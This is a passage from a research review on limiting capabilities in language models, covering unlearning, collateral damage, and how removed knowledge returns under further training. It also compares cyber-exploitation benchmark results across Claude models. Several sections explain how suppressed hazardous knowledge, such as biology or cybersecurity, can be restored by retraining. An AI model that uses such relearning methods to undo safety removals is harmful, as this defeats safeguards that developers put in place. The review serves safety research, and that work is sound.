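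Some of the preregistered predictions failed. The order under GPTQ did not carry over from one model to another, and the forecast error missed the target of 0.10. With a different correction for guessing, choosing an answer was more robust than writing one in only five of eight models, when the prediction required seven. The failure that matters most for limiting capabilities was on tasks with long answers (reasoning, coding, instruction following and function calling), where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their position in the order, short of the required 75%. The shared order may therefore not cover the capabilities that developers most want to limit, such as exploiting a software flaw, which takes many steps.

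### Fragility as a baseline

A capability that fails under any damage will appear entangled with everything. Suppose a developer removes a model's hacking ability and three other abilities decline. The developer also adds random noise to a copy of the original model, just enough to harm a separate set of unrelated tasks as much as the removal did.

| Ability | Drop after removing hacking | Drop after random noise | Difference |
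|---|---|---|---|
| Adding four numbers | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Writing software | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Naming capitals | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Unlearning hacking harms addition most, but noise would have harmed it almost as much. Only software writing seems specifically linked to hacking. A gentler unlearning method might therefore avoid most of the loss in addition, but the loss in software writing may persist as long as the method removes hacking by destroying something the two abilities share.

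Fragility could also make transfer look like a better predictor than it is. Almost any training may change a fragile ability, for better or worse. Such an ability would show large transfer from many tasks and large losses when many other abilities are removed, so transfer and loss would correlate even if no particular pair of tasks had anything in common. A researcher would therefore have to show that transfer predicts damage better than fragility alone does.

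Wang and Bagci did not test unlearning, which targets a particular capability, so nobody knows how much of its collateral damage is due to general fragility. It could be a lot, since the damage in Zhang, Choshen and Andreas's random-answer experiments depended mainly on which skill was tested.

### One fact, several formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that models often store a fact separately for each kind of question. The four formats in Wang and Bagci's tests may therefore draw on separate records, even though they ask for the same knowledge. Elhelo and colleagues tracked 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries, through 105 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model saved during its training. If the model had a single record of each fact, then whenever it could retrieve a fact in one format, it should have been able to do so in every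 other format it had learned. It failed to do so in 48% of the cases they could test. They counted a format as learned once the model could retrieve a quarter of the facts in it, so some of these failures may have occurred because the model still handled the format poorly.

They then searched other models for small sets of neurons and attention heads needed to recall one fact in one format. In a typical test with the official languages of countries, deleting such a set lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The search favored sets whose deletion leaves everything else intact, so the formats may still share other neurons and heads.

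To compare formats, Elhelo and colleagues gave each one an entanglement score:

score = ⅓ × [(1 − drop in the target) + average damage to other facts in that format + average damage to the same fact in other formats].

For instance, a target drop of 80% with damage of 5% and 8% gives (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.08)/3 = 0.11. The average was 0.21 for formats in which the model recognizes an answer, such as multiple choice or true-or-false questions, and 0.11 for formats in which it produces one. Part of this gap may come from guessing, because a model that has lost a fact can still get half of the true-or-false questions right.

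A model can also use different components to retrieve a fact when it reasons before answering. In one test on Gemma-2-9B, deleting a format's own components lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Deleting another format's components hardly affected direct answers, but lowered accuracy by 11% to 31% when the model reasoned first. A limit that looks complete when a model answers directly may therefore be only partial when it reasons first.

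These results make it harder to map capabilities using benchmarks, because a benchmark usually tests a subject in only one format. Suppose a developer removes medical knowledge from a model using multiple-choice questions, then tests the model on three subjects in two formats. The table shows hypothetical drops in accuracy.

| Subject | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40 | 10 |
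| Biology | 15 | 4 |
| History | 13 | 1 |

History lost almost as much as biology on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so most of biology's loss came from the format. The low numbers in the last column also show that much of the medical knowledge survived. A developer who saw only the multiple-choice scores for medicine and biology might conclude that the two are entangled, but they would have looked nearly separate if the biology benchmark had used written answers.

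Published comparisons already contain this kind of error. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 rankings of which tasks fail first, either correcting for chance or comparing tasks within one format. Nine of the differences shrank, vanished or reversed. In their own experiments, the ability kept differed more between the most and least robust formats (0.42) than between the most and least robust quarters of tasks (0.33). Avoiding this error in a transfer matrix requires testing every subject in several formats and keeping the results for each format separate.

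### The nearest direct tests

A direct test would measure transfer between tasks, limit a model's ability at some of them, and check how well transfer predicted the damage to others, for task pairs not used to fit the forecast. A search found no study that does this for unlearning or data filtering, though two come close in different ways.

*PreUnlearn* forecasts unlearning damage on held-out topics, but from features of the text instead of measured transfer. Its researchers sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets from each. They unlearned each set separately, using three methods and two language models, and tested every resulting model on passages from all the topics. They measured the damage as

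damage ratio = log(perplexity on test passages after ÷ before) / log(perplexity on forget set after ÷ before).

If perplexity quadruples on the forget set and doubles on the test passages, the ratio is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

The forecast uses 80 features, including passage length, variety of words and the distance in meaning between the two sets of passages. Distance was the strongest predictor, as Dolgova and Stich's work on neighboring examples would suggest. The researchers fitted three statistical methods to nine topics and tested them on the tenth. The statistical method that did best in cross-validation on the nine topics explained between 50% and 87% of the variance on the tenth, depending on the model and unlearning method.

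This is good evidence that some collateral damage is predictable before unlearning, although it comes from a single fully held-out topic. The paper compares its forecast with distance alone, but not with the average damage to each set of test passages, so some of the forecast's success could come from identifying passages that are easily damaged. Text features also can't capture differences between models, such as those that Wybitul and colleagues built into their six Wikipedia models.

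A forecast made for one unlearning method may not hold for another. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that facts with many strong connections to other facts were more likely than average to survive one unlearning method but less likely than average to survive another, based on gradient ascent.

The other study measures both unlearning and something close to transfer, but makes no forecast. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about fictional authors in one language and tested it on those facts in five. They then made it unlearn some of the facts in one language and tested it again. The table shows scores for facts learned and unlearned in English.

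| Language of the question | Score before unlearning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 |
| Russian | 15 | −9 |
| Chinese | 14 | −4 |
| German | 11 | −7 |
| Turkish | 10 | −4 |

When a model is taught facts in one language, its score on them in another language is a rough measure of transfer. After the model unlearned the facts in the language it had learned them in, the drop in each other language correlated at 0.82 with the earlier score in that language, across all 20 pairs of languages. Some of this is arithmetic, because a score of 5 can't fall by more than 5, but the correlation is still about 0.71 when each drop is measured as a share of the earlier score.

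This is encouraging for forecasting which capabilities are lost, but it only compares known cases, and many of the scores are low and noisy. The two tasks, giving the same fact in different languages, are also much more alike than most pairs of capabilities. Direction mattered here too. Unlearning in English lowered scores on German answers by 41 points when the model had learned the facts in German, while unlearning in German lowered scores on English answers by only 17 points when it had learned them in English.

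A proper test could combine transfer with the fragility baseline. For each limited capability A and kept capability B, a researcher would fit

damage to B ≈ s_A × n_B + w × T(A→B),

where s_A is how harmful limiting A is in general, n_B is B's fragility under random damage, T(A→B) is the measured transfer, and w is a single constant for all pairs. The researcher would estimate s_A from a few unrelated tasks, fit w on some pairs, and predict the damage for others. Transfer would be useful if the second term made those predictions more accurate.

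## What relearning reveals

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn capability A, then trains it on capability B and finds that A has come back. Training on B may have rebuilt A because the two share machinery, which is the case the return forecast covers. But the unlearning may have only suppressed A, and many kinds of further training might then restore it. A's score rises either way, so the rise alone doesn't show that A and B are entangled.

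In the earlier example with school subjects, the algebra score fell to 10 after unlearning, and transfer from arithmetic predicted a recovery to 35. If training on French vocabulary, which has no transfer to algebra, also brought the score back to 35, the unlearning had probably only hidden the algebra ability, not removed it.

### The accessible-facts test

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a way to detect facts that remain in a model after unlearning, without teaching them again. Deeb and Roger choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining can't teach the tested facts, so if the model knows them afterward, they must have survived in its weights.

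Under their strict standard for removal, a model has completely lost a fact only if its weights have zero *mutual information* with the answer, which means that knowing the weights doesn't help anyone guess it. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights of a model that had lost this fact should not have differed in any predictable way.

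They tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. Their measure was

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining).

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method when the methods were set to lose no more than 5% of accuracy on retained questions. Guessing inflates this figure slightly. If the original model scored 75%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of 66%, which is 82% of the way from guessing (25%) to the original score. Stronger unlearning hardly reduced recovery, and retraining still recovered the dates of events after RMU had lowered accuracy on retained questions to 25%.

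The results differed for facts the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, namely the birth years of invented people. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, the models unlearned with those two methods did little better than one that had never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Experiments on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

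The dates of unrelated events are linked only because the model unlearned them together. Before unlearning, training on some of the dates would have done almost nothing for the others, so a transfer matrix would have had values near zero and predicted that relearning some dates would not bring back the rest. Unlearning apparently created the transfer by suppressing all the dates in a similar way.

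A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a small model so that it no longer produced a secret. A simple classifier could still read the secret perfectly from the edited model's internal activity, and training on the secret itself restored it within three steps. But training on related background text never raised the secret's probability above 0.3%, and a randomly initialized model stayed below 1.6%, so this test alone would have suggested that the secret was gone.

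Deeb and Roger's test also doesn't cover capabilities such as coding. Training on some programming problems teaches a model to solve others, so researchers can't divide the problems into two independent groups.

### Topic or sentence structure

If relearning depends on shared knowledge, training on text closer to the unlearned topic should restore more of what the model lost. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR that makes this comparison. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, they used a passage about the main character, a more general text about wizards and magic, and meaningless placeholder Latin. None of these contained the answers to the test questions. They measured how much of the original model's answer reappeared after retraining by finding the longest sequence of words that the old and new answers shared in the same order, then dividing its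 word count by that of the original answer. The table shows the scores when gradient ascent was the unlearning method.

| Removed knowledge | Before further training | Closely related text | Loosely related text | Placeholder text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous science | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Models recovered more of the removed knowledge when the further training overlapped more with it. Across three unlearning methods and three subjects, the closely related text restored the most in eight of nine cases, and the placeholder text always restored the least. But some of the models were already writing poorly before the further training. After gradient ascent on hazardous science, the model's answers to ordinary retained questions had a perplexity of 108 under the original model, compared with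 1.4 for the original model's own answers. Part of the recovery may come from the model learning to write normal sentences again.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that the three sets of text also differed in size, so a single pass through a larger set meant more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, the advantage of closely related text largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter case, even the placeholder text did about as well as the others.

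They then tested whether sentence structure matters more than topic, using a model that knew facts about 200 invented authors and had to forget ten of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given a place and date of birth. One set of further training asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another set asked for the full names of different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they used

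similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

By this measure, "cat" and "cart" have a similarity of 0.75. The name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

The structure of the relearning data mattered much more than its topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on text about the same authors restored none of their names, even though the text contained them. Training on name questions about other authors restored the names after a few steps.

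This probably happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the wording. The answers all followed a pattern such as "The full name of the author is", and gradient ascent raised the loss on this repeated phrase more than on the names. Training on the same phrase with other names restored both the phrase and the forgotten names. The gradients of the two sets of name questions were also closely aligned in the unlearned model, probably because of this shared phrasing.

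This experiment used unusually repetitive questions about facts the model had learned by fine-tuning. Structure may matter less for knowledge a model picked up from varied text. Still, a researcher comparing how well several kinds of training restore a capability should give them the same format and number of steps.

### Recovery across unrelated subjects

Two subjects can also appear entangled because the same method suppressed both. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity through changes to their internal activity. Training these models on one subject restored knowledge of the other, but training on unrelated material did not.

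Biology texts can't teach a model about software flaws. More likely, the unlearning had distorted the model's activity in a similar way for both subjects, so correcting it for one also corrected it for the other. If so, the recovery shows that the unlearning suppressed both subjects through a common mechanism, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary model uses the same mechanisms for biology and cybersecurity. A developer could test that by training the original model on biology and measuring the change in its cybersecurity score.

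The same mechanism may account for some collateral damage. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 60% on neighboring biology questions and from 75% to 50% on computer security questions. After a little training on material from the forget domain, both returned to exactly their original levels. These tests were small, and the training text may have contained some of the neighboring knowledge. But such a quick and complete recovery suggests that the model never lost that knowledge. A drop in accuracy on neighboring topics measured right after unlearning may therefore overstate what the model has permanently lost.

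### Repairing a broken model

Further training can also restore a capability by restoring the model's performance in general. Ataee and Triantafillou gave each unlearned model the same small amount of training on the forget domain. The table shows accuracy in percent before unlearning, after unlearning, and after the further training.

| Model and method | Removed subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
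| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 57.0 → 29.4 → 56.8 | 65.7 → 64.7 → 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | 57.0 → 25.7 → 25.7 | 65.7 → 26.8 → 28.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, gradient ascent | 54.6 → 24.5 → 41.0 | 60.4 → 26.3 → 54.5 |

With RMU, general knowledge scores hardly changed while scores on the removed subjects fell and then recovered, so RMU had probably only suppressed that knowledge. Gradient ascent broke both models, which scored close to guessing on every subject. Zephyr then regained 83% of the accuracy it had lost in general knowledge and 55% of what it had lost in the removed subjects. Much of the recovery in the removed subjects may only mean that Zephyr could answer multiple-choice questions again. This is a single case, and other models that unlearning had broken did not recover.

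The Llama model in the second row regained nothing in the removed subjects. Judged on those subjects alone, its unlearning would seem the most durable in the table, but the model had also lost nearly everything else. Relearning results therefore need a score for general ability alongside the score for the removed capability.

Recovery is also easier to interpret as a share of what the model had lost. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model unlearned with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy, while the one unlearned with direct preference optimization regained only 6. But the second model had lost only about 5 points. All five methods that changed the model's answers without breaking it ended within a point of the original accuracy on the removed subjects. The TRIAGE paper reports a rank correlation of 0.65 between recovery and a measure of how much unlearning had changed the weights' sensitivity to forget-domain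 text. Most of this correlation seems to come from methods that changed almost nothing and so had nothing to recover. Among those five methods, the paper's figures give a correlation of about −0.4.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by whether it also damages retained abilities and whether further training reverses it. They often found a general collapse that further training could undo, especially after many removal requests in a row. Developers want lasting loss of the target without other damage, but this was very hard to achieve, and the paper reports only one case that seems to qualify.

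In their experiments, training on the removed data restored the forgotten content fastest, while training on retained or unrelated data worked more slowly. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which a model can seem robust when further training uses only retained data but regain most of the forgotten content when it also includes the removed examples. Those examples can teach the content again, so their effect is informative only when compared with how fast a model learns the content for the first time.

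### A reference that never learned the capability

The control that separates teaching from lifted suppression is a second model that never learned A. A researcher gives it the same further training on B and calculates

excess return = (rise in A in the unlearned model) − (rise in A in the reference model).

Three hypothetical experiments show how to interpret the result. In each, training on B raises the unlearned model's score on A from 10 to 50.

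| A in the reference model | Unrelated tasks in the unlearned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 → 48 | 80 → 80 | B teaches A |
| 10 → 12 | 80 → 80 | Unlearning suppressed A |
| 10 → 12 | 30 → 75 | Unlearning broke the model |

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, applied this control to *knowledge graphs*, which are collections of facts that each link two things, such as a person and an employer. Their models store a list of numbers for every person, place or thing and use these to judge how plausible a fact is. The simplest model also stores numbers for each relation and scores a fact by

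distance = |first thing + relation − second thing|,

where a smaller distance means a more plausible fact.

Suppose each list contains just one number. Ana is at 2, the clinic is at 5, and "works at" is 3, so the distance for "Ana works at the clinic" is |2 + 3 − 5| = 0. Lima is at 3 and "lives in" is 1, so the distance for "Ana lives in Lima" is also 0. To unlearn where Ana works, a method moves Ana to 4, which raises the distance for the clinic fact to 2 but also raises the distance for the Lima fact to 2. Later, someone trains the model on the true fact that Ana lives in Lima. This moves Ana back to 2, which returns the distance for the clinic fact to 0, so the model recovers that fact too.

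Fazel and colleagues deleted a tenth of the facts from each of two large graphs, then trained the unlearned models on other true facts, as a user would when a graph grows. They did the same with a reference model retrained from scratch without the deleted facts. The reference model also recovered some of the deleted facts, because facts in a graph help predict one another. For example, someone's city and coworkers make their employer easier to guess. But Fazel and colleagues note that a language model retrained without facts about invented authors regains none of those facts from harmless training.

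They measured recovery by how high each model ranked the deleted facts among the alternatives. The score is the average of 1/rank, so a fact in first place counts as 1 and a fact in fourth place as 0.25. They call the excess recovery *leakage* and report it as a share of the knowledge that perfect removal would erase, which is the original model's score minus the reference model's. On a graph drawn from the database Freebase, two existing unlearning methods had leakage of 76% and 129% in the simplest model. Most of what a naive test would count as recovery was therefore due to the unlearning method, but some would have happened even after full retraining.

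The excess arose because unlearning had damaged retained facts that shared a person or place with the deleted ones, and later training repaired this damage by reversing the edit. The two forecasts are therefore linked, since collateral damage is one reason removed facts come back in this setting. A method that causes less collateral damage should also make the removal last longer.

### Methods that resist relearning

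Fazel and colleagues' own method, kernel-anticipated unlearning, uses gradients to predict how later training will move the model, and looks for an edit that will survive. In a simplified version of their theory, the share of an edit that survives in a given direction is

share kept = σ / (λ + σ),

where λ is how strongly a move in that direction affects the later training facts, and σ is larger when the later training is shorter. With σ = 1, an edit keeps 10% of its size in a direction where λ is 9, and 80% where λ is 0.25. The method therefore favors directions that later training hardly touches.

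The new method reduced leakage by 46% to 63% on the Freebase graph and by 50% to 82% on the other graph, compared with the better of the two existing methods, and it preserved retained facts better. Adding older defenses to an existing method reduced leakage by at most 11%. In a separate comparison, removing the prediction step from the new method more than doubled its leakage, from 0.011 to 0.025. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can use gradients to forecast the return of removed facts, at least well enough to choose a better edit. However, these models are much simpler than language models, and it is obvious which numbers two facts share in them.

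For language models, Yoon and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning, so that the method can't succeed by suppressing one repeated phrase. In their experiment with invented authors, paraphrasing lowered the average similarity between the forget questions and the later training questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning, none of the forgotten names returned. An average score on retained authors also rose from 0.16 to 0.31, partly because the model needed fewer steps to forget.

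*Distance Is Not Enough* introduces another method, FRP, and compares it with RMU and *negative preference optimization*, which penalizes answers that agree with the forget set. FRP's models regained less of what they had unlearned under most of the conditions that restored anything. But in one comparison, three of the five training procedures were too weak to restore much in any model, so a single failed attempt at relearning is poor evidence that the removal will last.

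These studies measure recovery differently, so their reductions aren't directly comparable with Deeb and Roger's 88%. But they show that much of the recovery depends on the unlearning method and can be avoided.

### Which results are evidence of entanglement

If training on B raises the reference model's performance on A, that is the clearest evidence that B rebuilds A. The reference model has no suppressed knowledge of A to recover, so the rise must come from what B teaches, combined with what the model already knew. Even after a perfect removal, a developer should expect A to return by at least this much if training on B continues. The rise is also the transfer from B to A in a model that lacks A, which is the quantity needed for the return forecast.

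The excess is evidence about the unlearning. It can involve shared machinery, as it did in the knowledge graphs, where the deleted and retained facts used the same numbers. But a better method cut it by roughly half or more without changing the facts, so its size reflects the method as much as the two capabilities. The return of unrelated dates, and of cybersecurity after training on biology, is also evidence about the unlearning. Neither is a reason to think those subjects would be hard to separate by data filtering.

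Most relearning experiments on language models have no reference model trained without the capability, because making one would require another pretraining run. A small filtered model can substitute and takes less compute. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models already serve this purpose for hazardous biology, where further training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect. A reference is even more important for a skill such as coding or planning, because related practice can teach the skill, but filtering is also less likely to produce a good reference there.

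## Evidence from released models

A developer who can't afford to train a reference model can study models that companies have already released. Researchers have tested hundreds of them on many of the same benchmarks. If two capabilities are hard to separate, models that are good at one should also be good at the other.

### A few dimensions explain most scores

*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden abilities that could account for a table of test scores. It models each score as

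score of model i on benchmark j ≈ Σₖ Lⱼₖ Fᵢₖ,

where Fᵢₖ is the model's level of ability k and Lⱼₖ, the *loading*, is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability. When two benchmarks load on the same ability, scores on them rise and fall together. *Principal component analysis* is a close relative that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models.

Early analyses found a few broad abilities underlying models' benchmark scores. Burnell, Hao and Conway (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of pretrained models. The first component was a weighted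 average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasized math and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

More recent analyses tend to find one dominant dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the first component explained 79% of the variance among 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The number of smaller factors depends partly on the statistical rule used to count them.

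Even benchmarks on different subjects rank models similarly. The research group Epoch AI calculated a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that almost every capability is entangled with every other.

### Why the correlations are weak evidence

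More compute raises nearly all of a model's scores, so two capabilities can correlate strongly across models even if improving one weakens the other within a given model. Suppose a company trains two models at each of three sizes, one with extra coding text and one with extra chemistry text.

| Size | Extra text | Coding | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Coding | 25 | 15 |
| Small | Chemistry | 15 | 25 |
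| Medium | Coding | 45 | 35 |
| Medium | Chemistry | 35 | 45 |
| Large | Coding | 65 | 55 |
| Large | Chemistry | 55 | 65 |

Across all six models, coding and chemistry correlate at 0.83. Within each size, the model that is better at coding is worse at chemistry. The correlation is −1 after subtracting each size's average. A developer who saw only the 0.83 might wrongly conclude that limiting chemistry would damage coding.

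Model size explains part of the correlation in real data too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analyzed 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Controlling for the number of parameters reduced it to 0.48 and made the correlations between some pairs of tasks slightly negative. The remaining 0.48 may still include the effects of more or better training data, which also improves models.

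Developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Adjusting for date lowered the general factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop.

A second problem is that companies usually try to improve many capabilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a developer could leave out a capability far more easily in the contingent one.

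Models that depart from the general trend are more informative, because a model that is strong at one task and weak at another shows that the combination is possible. Epoch AI found a second, smaller component on which models score higher if they do well on tests of using computers to complete long tasks and poorly on tests of video understanding and advanced math. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI suggests that it reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents, which would be mild evidence for the contingent world.

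### The attempt to reduce hacking skills in Claude Opus 4.7

The clearest public case of a company trying to create such an uneven profile is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, and limited access to it because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic wrote that while training Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these capabilities. It also reported that Opus 4.7 was notably better at advanced software engineering than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.7 announcement does not give the method or the size of the reduction.

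Some results come from the *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. In one test, models had to reproduce known software flaws from a short description. In another, they had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working *exploits*, which are attacks that use a flaw. The models ran without the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests.

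| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced a known flaw | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Partial or complete Firefox exploit | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Complete Firefox exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Opus 4.7 reproduced almost 90% as many flaws as Mythos Preview but completed very few exploits. A successful effort to limit exploitation might produce this result. However, the comparison leaves out Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 would have been equally weak at exploits without that effort.

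Six weeks later, Opus 4.8 was clearly better at the Firefox test, but the two models were roughly equal on a different test of finding and exploiting flaws. With the filters on, neither model made any progress on the Firefox test. Such filters restrict what users can get from a model but don't remove the ability from its weights.

### Claude Opus 5 as a natural experiment

In July 2026, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and any skill it has in them probably comes from general improvement. The natural comparisons are its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic restricts to vetted users.

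The tests measure different stages of an attack. OSS-Fuzz gives a model about 830 starting points in open-source software and no hints about where the flaws are. A model scores if it causes a memory error, and scores more if it builds an exploit. The Firefox test begins with crashes that an older model has already found. ExploitBench asks for exploits of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. CyScenarioBench simulates attacks with many steps. The last column below shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was closed by Opus 5:

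share closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8).

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox, partial or complete exploit | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
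| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but completed fewer exploits. Anthropic draws the same contrast from the Firefox results, but that test supplies the crashes, so partial success there measures an early stage of exploitation, not the ability to find flaws. The evidence about finding flaws comes mainly from OSS-Fuzz. Some of the other figures are noisy because CyScenarioBench had only nine challenges and the OSS-Fuzz exploit counts were 4 and 13.

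The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw little difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It gave an early version of Opus 5 three simulated networks to attack. On the first, a company network with weak security, Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts, which was comparable to Mythos 5. On the second, which had some basic defenses, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. It did not complete the third, an industrial control system, but got further on average than Mythos 5.

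The institute's networks contained common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so success on them may depend more on planning and persistence than on building new exploits. CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks, yet Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 on it. The gap between the models therefore depends on which cyber tasks are tested, so "hacking" is too broad a category for a single forecast.

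### What the case suggests about the two forecasts

Coding is the kept capability most relevant to the return forecast, and it is where Opus 5 made some of its largest gains over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also found flaws at twice the rate of Opus 4.8, nearly matching Mythos 5, which suggests that the ability to find flaws comes with general coding skill. It produced complete Firefox exploits at six times the rate of Opus 4.8 but still far less often than Mythos 5, so the ability to exploit flaws seems to come only partly with coding skill.

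Coding and finding security flaws are probably hard to separate, because a programmer who checks code for mistakes will notice some that an attacker could use. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model tested under Meta's safety framework, warns that models with strong coding skills may be able to automate cyber tasks. But building an exploit takes specialized knowledge that ordinary programming rarely requires, so coding practice should help less with that.

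Training text may also have contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes AI's skill at finding flaws in public code to large training datasets. If Opus 5 learned to find flaws from its pretraining text, later training on coding may only have brought out that knowledge. In that case, less of the ability might return if a developer filtered the pretraining data.

Anthropic's rules for using Opus 5 reflect this overlap. The company lets all users search source code for flaws, because that is a normal part of writing secure software. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Restricting the search for flaws in source code would remove something many customers want, so restricting exploitation is more practical.

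As for the forecast of side effects, training Opus 5 without deliberate cyber tasks did no obvious harm to its other capabilities. It was substantially better than Opus 4.8 in most areas and matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests outside cybersecurity. But deliberate cyber training might have made it even better at coding. General progress could easily hide a loss of a few points, as it could have in Opus 4.7. Measuring any loss would require comparing Opus 5 with a second version trained the same way except for added cyber tasks.

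### Other explanations for the gap

The difference between finding and exploiting flaws might not reflect any missing training. Exploitation is harder, and a slightly weaker model falls further behind on hard tasks than on easy ones. Suppose all cyber tasks depend on one ability θ, and a model succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b−θ)).

If Mythos 5 had an ability of 4 and Opus 5 an ability of 3, they would succeed 98% and 95% of the time on a finding task with difficulty 0, and 62% and 38% of the time on an exploitation task with difficulty 3.5. The gap is much larger in exploitation even though both tasks depend on the same ability. The actual finding scores may also be close to a practical ceiling, because Mythos Preview already found flaws in 77% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, only slightly fewer than the two newer models.

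Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 in exploitation, but it performed about as well, and sometimes slightly better, on Anthropic's automated tests of hazardous chemistry and biology. If Opus 5 were simply weaker, it should have fallen behind on these tests too, at least on the harder ones. The results suggest that the exploitation gap is partly specific to cyber skills. But the chemistry and biology tests may have been too easy to separate the models, and Anthropic judged Mythos 5 stronger in that field based on other evidence.

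The two models also differ in ways that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. They belong to different product lines and probably differ in size, so some of the gap may come from compute. Anthropic describes the training data for Opus 5 only as a mix of public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models. Not training "deliberately" on cyber tasks restricts the data much less than filtering out text about hacking would. Text written by a more capable model could also pass on some of its cyber skills, as unrestricted teachers did in the distillation experiments.

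### Whether the gap lasts

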